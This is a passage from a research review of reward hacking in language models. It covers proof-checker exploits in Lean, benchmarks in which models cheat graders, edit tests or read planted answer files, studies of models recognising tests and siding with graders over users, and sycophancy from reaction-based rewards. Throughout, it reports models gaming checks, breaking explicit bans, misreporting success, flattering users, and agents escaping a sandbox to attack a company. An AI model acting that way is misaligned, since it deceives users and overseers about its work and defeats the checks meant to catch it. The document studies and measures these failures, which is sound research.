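4. The hidden error still stopped Lean from registering the theorem. The kernel therefore never checked it, and the usual warning about placeholders never appeared.

A grader that treats the absence of errors as success would reward such a proof. Kim Morrison replied to Zhu that this was a bug in the user interface, not in the logic, because nobody could use the false theorem to prove anything else. But the distinction makes no difference to training, because the grader's output determines the policy's reward.

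The reported skill may have come partly from this exploit. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, noted that the functions Ren and colleagues had highlighted are one way to cause the error about levels. Two of the three invalid proofs were the smaller model's solutions to PutnamBench problems, but this doesn't show that all 13 extra solutions were invalid.

*LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model learned the trick through reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's paper does not show how often the trick appeared before and after that stage. The smaller model's 13 extra solutions came from a mode that writes proofs without reasoning first. DeepSeek trained this mode partly by fine-tuning on proofs that Lean had accepted, which could also have reinforced the trick.

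### Which checks catch a false proof

Rute and the participants in Zhu's discussion worked out how common checks handle this exploit:

| Check | Result for the false proof |
| --- | --- |
| Compile the file and look for errors | Accepts it |
| Send the registered theorems through the kernel again | Accepts it, because there is no theorem to check |
| Ask Lean which axioms the theorem depends on | Catches it, because the theorem doesn't exist |
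| Compare the submission with a reference file | Catches it, because the theorem is missing |

A text search for placeholders can also miss an incomplete proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof by DeepSeek's smaller model that tried several methods and then fell back on `apply?`. The proof compiled and passed a search for "sorry", Lean's usual placeholder. When the researchers had Lean list the theorem's axioms, the placeholder was among them. The paper attributes this to the bug that Zhu traced, but Lean had evidently registered this theorem, so the failure can't have been exactly the same.

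An exploit that works on every theorem can come to dominate a training run. Gittis (2025), in *Potential tactic bug*, reported that a prover's score on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, had suddenly risen to 99.83 percent. All the proofs used the same bug. In the example Gittis posted, the proof was an attempt to show that 2 is less than 2, which had nothing to do with the theorem, and Lean's display showed nothing left to prove. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same few lines would work for any problem.

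Flaws in the kernel itself are rarer but do occur. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that the release fixed a kernel flaw Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make it accept any theorem. It did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

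Another release fixed a flaw that did work against comparator. The Lean Language Reference notes that nanoda, an independent checker, did not have this flaw. But a second checker helps only if the same proof can't get past both, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

Exploiting either kernel flaw requires a proof that contains its own program, which current models can write. In Rajan's attack on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.1, Sonnet 5.5 got a false solution accepted by defining a new Lean command that switched off the kernel's check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks in the training reward itself. Strict checks take more computing power, but finding an exploit after training could mean repeating the whole run.

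### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel would accept a valid proof of a badly translated problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and found 398 defects that a program could confirm. They checked several versions of the same collections, about 10,000 problems in all, so the total counts some defects more than once. Just over half, 208, were in DeepSeek's ProverBench, and most of those were statements declared as axioms or left as placeholders. A prover may be able to cite such a statement as if it had already been proved.

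Other defects come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something else. Some translations contain contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive any conclusion. Others are easier than the original problem. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved one of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until then. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 published proofs, therefore separates invalid proofs, mismatched statements and contradictory assumptions, which would be combined in a single benchmark score.

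A bad translation can also make a problem impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such problems and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the original versions, but after correction one solved three and the other solved two. If such a problem were used in training, a model could earn a reward on it only through an exploit like the one Gittis found.

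Programs can detect some of these defects, such as a subtraction that might go below zero, but they cannot check whether a statement expresses what its author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models for this on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct, so people still have to read the statements it flags.

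## Tests of finished models that could cheat their graders

An audit can show that a grader accepts wrong work, but not whether a model would submit it. To find out, researchers take a model whose training is over, give it a task with a weakness in its grading, and record what it does. The score no longer changes the model, so any cheating reflects habits from training and whatever the instructions encourage. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking in training, so evaluators need to consider loopholes in their own tasks too.

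### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a list sorted from smallest to largest, while one test expects the reverse. A program that follows the instructions fails, so a model can pass only by departing from them, usually by adding a special case for that test. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and no judge has to decide what the model was trying to do.

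*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on these tasks, and each model cheated on 78 to 100 percent of them. But a model that passes the tests and then points out that they contradict the text gets the same score as one that hides the contradiction. A programmer might also trust the tests over the text, so the rate is probably a better measure of a preference for passing tests than of dishonesty.

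*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used ordinary programming problems that can be solved honestly, but made it easy to hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. It looked for cheating with hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files, and compared all three with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Hidden tests should catch a program with stored answers, but an honest program with a bug should fail them too. *SpecBench* (2026) compares results on visible and hidden tests for long programs.

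Roth and colleagues tested four models on *EvilGenie*, with 100 attempts each, and none cheated more than 2 percent of the time. The same models had cheated on most tasks that they could not pass honestly. A likely reason is that models this strong can solve most of the *EvilGenie* problems.

### Planted loopholes with automatic records

Judges and human reviewers have to interpret what a model did, often from a long record that includes the model's own account of its work. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting loopholes in the test environments. They know in advance which action exploits each loophole, so a program can log that action without a judge. The method takes few resources to repeat across many tasks.

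Their first benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena (May 2026), adds a simulated file system to 21 text games. The model can list, read and write files while it plays, and some of the files offer a way to cheat. Twelve models each played every game 15 times, in five sets of three. The table shows the share of sets in which each model cheated at least once.

| Planted loophole | Average of 12 models | Lowest | Highest |
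| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| A bug in the game's source code | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| A file that inserts text into what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

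Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to exploit the bug and by far the most likely to tamper with what its opponent read. A model's rate on one loophole is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another. The samples are also small, because only five games had a planted bug. That allows about 25 sets per model, so a single set changes a rate by four percentage points.

In further experiments with five models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder, for instance when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not stop it. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. When a model played ten Wordle games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, it almost always cheated again after cheating once. The paper calls this "addictive", though a simpler explanation is that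 the model now knew where to find the file.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026) applies the method to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. Each task's working directory has an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. File watchers log every time the model reads or writes one of these files.

GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of runs when given no warning. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9 percent, and a warning about a possible information leak reduced it to 5.7 percent. The model never opened the files when explicitly told not to access solution or test files. Roth and colleagues regard the general instruction as the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about a leak could remove it.

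Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, opened the files in 47.7 percent of runs without a warning and 59.8 percent with the general warning. With about 88 runs in each condition, that increase could be due to chance. It still opened them in 16.3 percent of runs when the prompt forbade reading the folder. In one run under the same ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that running the solution might be allowed because the instruction only mentioned reading it.

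A log of file access is reliable evidence of what a model did, but not of why. A search through every file in the working directory would presumably be flagged as a hack. The note inside the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so and offered to redo the task without them. That run counts as a hack, as does one in which a model copies the solution without telling the user.

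Half of the first hacks under the general warning came within the first quarter of the run. This suggests that models often find the files while looking around at the start, rather than turning to them after honest attempts fail. Models also cheated more on harder tasks, as they had in the games.

The watchers miss any exploit that does not touch the planted files, so the paper calls its rates a lower bound. That bound applies only to these tasks, and models may cheat less often in ordinary work, where the answers are not usually in a nearby folder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested less conspicuous opportunities, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from nearby metadata, and found rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek-R1 model.

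Among the four models that took all three tests, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. A single "reward hacking rate" for a model therefore means little without a description of how the test allowed cheating.

### From 2025 to late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. In another early demonstration, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the revised figures. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 percent of runs and never won a game fairly, and the earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36 percent of 123 runs.

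MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists METR's February and March findings on Claude Opus 4.6 among the year's attempts to cheat. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions taken to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

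That same month, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

The newest models appear to cheat much less. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. A TechRadar story of 6 December by Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, appears to draw on its figures, with the summary "The end of reward hacking?" The tracker's cheating test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

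| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest scores all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The margins of error are wide, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A model with a low average may still cheat consistently in a particular scenario, since one that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent.

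Gray Swan's definition also covers more than exploiting a grader. It includes crossing a boundary, as in one example where an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Rates from different tests cannot show a trend, because the opportunities differ. The better evidence comes from older and newer models from one developer on the same test:

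| Test | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena, average of four loopholes | o3: 16.0% | GPT-5.4: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |

The decline is uneven and does not extend to every kind of test. GPT-5-Codex, which came between o3 and GPT-5.4, averaged 23.3 percent on the games, and models from 2026 still passed most of the impossible programming tasks.

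### Models that recognise a test

A low rate of shortcut-taking could mean that a model no longer takes shortcuts, or that it recognises the tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried to separate these explanations using a task with a planted shortcut, adding a line to the prompt that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut fell from 57 to 53 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2.

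Fable 5.2 therefore cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, which suggests some real improvement. But much of its good behaviour in the second condition depended on being in a test. If it recognises a benchmark without any hint, its score will overstate its honesty elsewhere. The experiment covers only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

On a wider benchmark that peralice is helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although the two tie on Gray Swan's test. peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On closer inspection, the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the model's code. A judge that relies on the model's explanations could make the same mistake, whereas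 a file watcher could not. However, a folder full of answers is also easier to recognise as a trap.

The natural way to check whether a finished model cheats is to give it a task with an accidental flaw. peralice gave Fable 5.2 one such task, which was to produce a faster program. The model moved work outside the part that the grader measured and tuned the program to the evaluation data.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions from real work for the research group Transluce and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert. The 2 percent figure cannot be compared with benchmark rates because nobody had planted a loophole in these sessions, but it shows that such behaviour also occurs outside benchmarks.

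### Following what the grader is believed to reward

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks whether visible misbehaviour has fallen because models are becoming aligned or because they are "just getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards". A model that does the latter also behaves well as long as it believes its grader rewards good behaviour, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish it from an aligned model.

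With OpenAI, Apollo devised a test that changes the belief. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature of code and that users prefer its opposite. The other learned the reverse. The measure, which they define in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is

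$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here rate_f is how often the model's output has feature f rather than its opposite. The brackets show what the grader G and the other party D want, according to the documents. If the model uses the feature 70 percent of the time when the grader wants it and 30 percent when the other party wants it, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A single copy would not be enough, since a model might use a feature only because it had read about it so often.

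The researchers applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for o3 that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers on coding style. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

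| Stage of training | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. At the late stage, the model broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, so it apparently already behaved as if finishing were what counted.

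This is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning, which Højmark and colleagues consider incomplete. On tests aimed at this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent, so they must sometimes have done so without writing about the grader.

As a check on the method, they also measured a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Seeking reward is different from hacking it, however. A model can habitually skip difficult tests regardless of who grades it. Following a grader closely can also lead a model to behave well, if the grader is sound.

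The o3 result is compatible with Gray Swan's figures, because Højmark and colleagues tested an older model before any safety training, whereas Gray Swan tested finished products. But it gives a reason to doubt what a score of 0.8 percent means, since a model that optimises for its grader's approval has a strong incentive to behave honestly in a test of honesty. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

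### When the rule is unclear

Some apparent cheating may come from ambiguous instructions. In Hoang's chess experiment from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra used an engine in all 20 games under a prompt about "your ability". It won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final message. Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a file that defined it as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. With that definition, the model played five games without the engine and lost them all.

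The difference between 20 of 20 and 0 of 5 is too large to be chance. Only a win earned any score, so the model gave up its reward once the rule was clear. The definition did not forbid engines, but it may have alerted the model that someone was checking, so Hoang's test cannot separate the effect of understanding the rule from that of recognising the test's purpose.

Wording had large effects in other trials too. A definition reading only "Your own knowledge" led to engine use in 3 of 10 games, while three similar definitions that mentioned reasoning led to none. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which covers four scenarios, also reports that results depended heavily on the prompt.

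Ambiguous instructions cannot explain all the results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro read files in a folder that its instructions had put off limits. The fairest measure of deliberate cheating would count only runs that break an explicit rule, but it would miss models that exploit whatever nobody thought to forbid. Developers care about both behaviours, and their rates can differ greatly for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in about a third of runs when no rule forbade it, but never did so under an explicit ban.

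### Tracing a habit back to a reward

None of these benchmarks can show which reward signal led a model to cheat, because developers combine test suites, rubrics, reward models and user feedback, then add safety training. GPT-6.2 Astra may score better than Grok 4.7 because its graders were sounder, because it had more training against cheating, or because it is better at recognising when it is being tested. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect its score, and Roth and colleagues ran the three commercial models in their developers' own programs but the two open models in a shared one.

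The type of cheating doesn't reliably show which reward caused it either. A model that edits tests may have learned to do so from test-based rewards, but the Anthropic experiments described earlier are evidence that learned cheating can spread to unrelated behaviour. Højmark and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause by comparing stages of one training run, but every stage shares the same mixture of rewards. Tracing cheating to one reward signal would require training copies of the same model with different rewards, as Helff and colleagues did with their logic puzzles, and then giving each copy the same chance to cheat.

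## Reports from products trained on thumbs and emoji reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta trained three copies of a chatbot that differed only in how much a predicted heart reaction counted towards the reward, then gave all three to real users. Any difference between the copies can therefore be traced to that signal, which isn't possible when only a finished model is tested.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart. They do this on about 0.1 percent of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first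 day, but people who already like chatbots may be more inclined both to give hearts and to return.

### From rare hearts to a reward

Because hearts are so rare, Han and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to predict them. They trained it on a million responses, each shown with up to ten turns of conversation, and over-represented hearts so that 10 percent of the responses had one. They treated all the others as negative examples, although most satisfied users don't press anything.

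On 5,000 later conversations, the predictor scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85 percent of the time. It often failed to tell true statements from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped with the refusals, so the team used a separate safety reward to compensate.

The policy, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, wrote four responses to each prompt, and training reinforced the one that scored highest. The score weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in every run, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

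| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 (+18%) | 0.0293 (+33%) |
| Live heart rate, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

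Hearts per million responses rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.7 to 18.7 percent. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. The larger increase is much more certain, with an interval of 19 to 37 percent.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages mean little because the scores have no natural zero. The scores come from a model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of responses, and its training formula converts a gap in score into a predicted preference. Under that formula, a gap of 0.25 on every prompt would mean that annotators preferred the version trained without hearts about 56 percent of the time. Safety violations rose by a little over a point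 at either weight.

### Fooling the predictor or pleasing the user

A policy can raise its predicted rate of heart reactions by exploiting the predictor's errors, writing text that scores well but that real users ignore. It can also earn real hearts in ways the developers didn't want, such as flattering users or saying goodbye abruptly. The rate of hearts from live users rose, so at least part of the gain came from pleasing users rather than exploiting the predictor.

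The live gains were smaller than predicted, possibly because some of the improvement was only in the predictor's scores. But both predictions lie inside the intervals for the live results, so we can't tell from the trial whether this happened.

The extra farewells explain little of the increase. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If the added farewells kept that rate, they would account for about 2 of the 28 points. Most of the rest probably came from tone. The trained policies wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, at about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

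The predictor probably did overrate some of the farewells. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the policy with the highest weight said goodbye after each message, which a confused user has little reason to reward with a heart.

Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking in the policy trained on hearts with a weight of 0.1, but it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user was having a bad day, the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the policy offered encouragement and a list of resources. Whether this counts as hacking depends on whether the user wanted to talk.

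New data can correct a predictor that the policy has learned to exploit, because responses that users ignored become negative examples. It doesn't help when users really do keep putting hearts on an unwanted farewell, since even a perfect predictor would then reward it. For this problem, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. That should stop the repeated goodbyes, provided the helpfulness model gives them low scores.

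### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A live trial is less informative when it measures the same thing as the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and one change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

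OpenAI published no weights, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.1 on thumbs and the rest on the primary reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. With a weight of 0.4 on thumbs, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer leads once the weight on thumbs exceeds one third. If two separate changes each moved 0.2 of the weight towards signals that favour flattery, either could pass a test on its own, but together they would make training reward the flattering answer more. This would fit OpenAI's account that each change had looked beneficial individually.

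OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on these measures whether it has become more useful or more flattering, so the good result was weak evidence that the model had become more useful. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

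The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run with only that reward removed. It also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

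Some of the trouble started before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

Earlier versions of GPT-4o had also learned from users' preferences, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on interviews with people who had worked on the model, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on what it learned from their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors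 pick the better of two answers. OpenAI kept using the method for later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In May, OpenAI added that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy in its release process, take testers' impressions more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

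OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that by August the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is doubtful. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but OpenAI overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

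In December 2025, the Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balances them with expert review and safety systems. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much less the signals count than they did in April.

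OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep them. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that in October the company was aiming for 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

Many people sincerely liked GPT-4o. When OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, complaints about its colder tone led Altman to bring back GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company later announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day.

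### Four biases in predicted reactions

Another team at Meta decided against training directly on predicted reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between two responses. The team also trained models to predict user behaviour, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes.

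In a small study, these two predictors largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. The team still judged them unsuitable for reinforcement learning because of four biases:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do react to the final answer. The thumbs predictors therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The predictors learned to reward flattery and farewells.
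- The proportion of positive reactions varies widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the use without judging the response.
- Predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

The biases against questions and towards farewells match the results of Han's experiment, where the trained policies asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. The other two biases should do less harm when training compares several responses to the same prompt. The kind of chat and the earlier turns are the same for every response, so a predictor that relies on them raises or lowers all the scores together. This is less true if a response can make an ordinary chat look like a romantic one.

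Such shortcuts can also make a predictor seem better than it is. Han's 85 percent accuracy came from comparing responses in different conversations, so some of it may reflect the users' messages.

Nie and colleagues gave the predictors of thumbs-up and continued chat a smaller role. They helped rank the candidate responses from which the team selected the best as a training example.

### Version 12 and the 65 percent ceiling

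After the public launch in July 2024, Nie and colleagues compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day trial. They measured engagement breadth (the average share of the trial's periods in which a user engaged) and engagement depth (the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all). Seven of the eight new versions improved engagement. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.47 percent and depth by 18.2 percent.

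Version 12 raised breadth by 0.05 percent and lowered depth by 2.9 percent. Because breadth hardly changed, the drop in depth is unlikely to come from an influx of casual users, which could lower the average without anyone chatting less.

The team's offline judge had predicted a large improvement. On prompts from real users, it preferred version 12 to the previous version 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it preferred version 12 only 43.7 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic used to build the reward model. Version 12 appears to have scored well with the judge without pleasing users, whereas the cheerful responses did receive hearts from real users.

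The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning and aims for about 60 percent. The experiments with learned judges showed that the training reward can keep rising after real quality has peaked. A very high win rate suggests that the policy is writing responses unlike those the judge learned from, and the judge scores such responses less reliably.

Before training on a new batch of annotators' live chats, preference models chose the better response only 50 to 55 percent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50. After training on that batch, they reached 61 to 67 percent. It therefore makes more sense to optimise the chat model a little, collect new comparisons and retrain the judge than to keep optimising against an old judge.

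The exact figure of 65 percent has much less support. It comes from one clear failure among eight versions, and the paper elsewhere gives the limit as 70 percent. Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling and improved engagement again, but the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis, which had become much more common in versions 11 and 12. Emojis alone cannot explain the failure, because version 11 was one of the most successful versions.

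Style can also change for reasons other than the reward. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the policy copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Correcting the reward model alone would not have solved this, so the team also began cleaning the training prompts.

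Before the trial, the two offline win rates for version 12 contradicted each other. Live engagement showed that the lower one was more reliable. The team now monitors both and treats a large gap as a warning, which could catch a similar failure before it reaches users.

### The case for reactions

Reactions come from the people a product is meant to serve. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow written guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. Users also outnumber any team of annotators. Reactions to single responses seem nearly as informative as direct comparisons. When Han and colleagues kept only one response from each pair in a public dataset, a reward model trained on the remaining labels was only about 3 percent less accurate at choosing the better response.

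Predicted hearts also closely tracked real ones. Han and colleagues compared the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts during live trials for ten versions of Meta's chatbot, and found a correlation of 0.95. Every version answered the same prompts, so differences between users' messages could not have produced the correlation.

However, none of those ten versions had been optimised for hearts. The correlation supports using the predictor to choose between models developed for other reasons, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a policy is trained against the predictor. The three policies in the main experiment are a harder test, and the predictor ranked them correctly, although it may have overestimated the gains.

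Live reactions can also expose tricks that work only on a model. A learned judge might accept a lone brace or the words "Thought process:" as an answer, but few users would give either a heart. Negative reactions may be especially useful for finding faults, since OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, it also found that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

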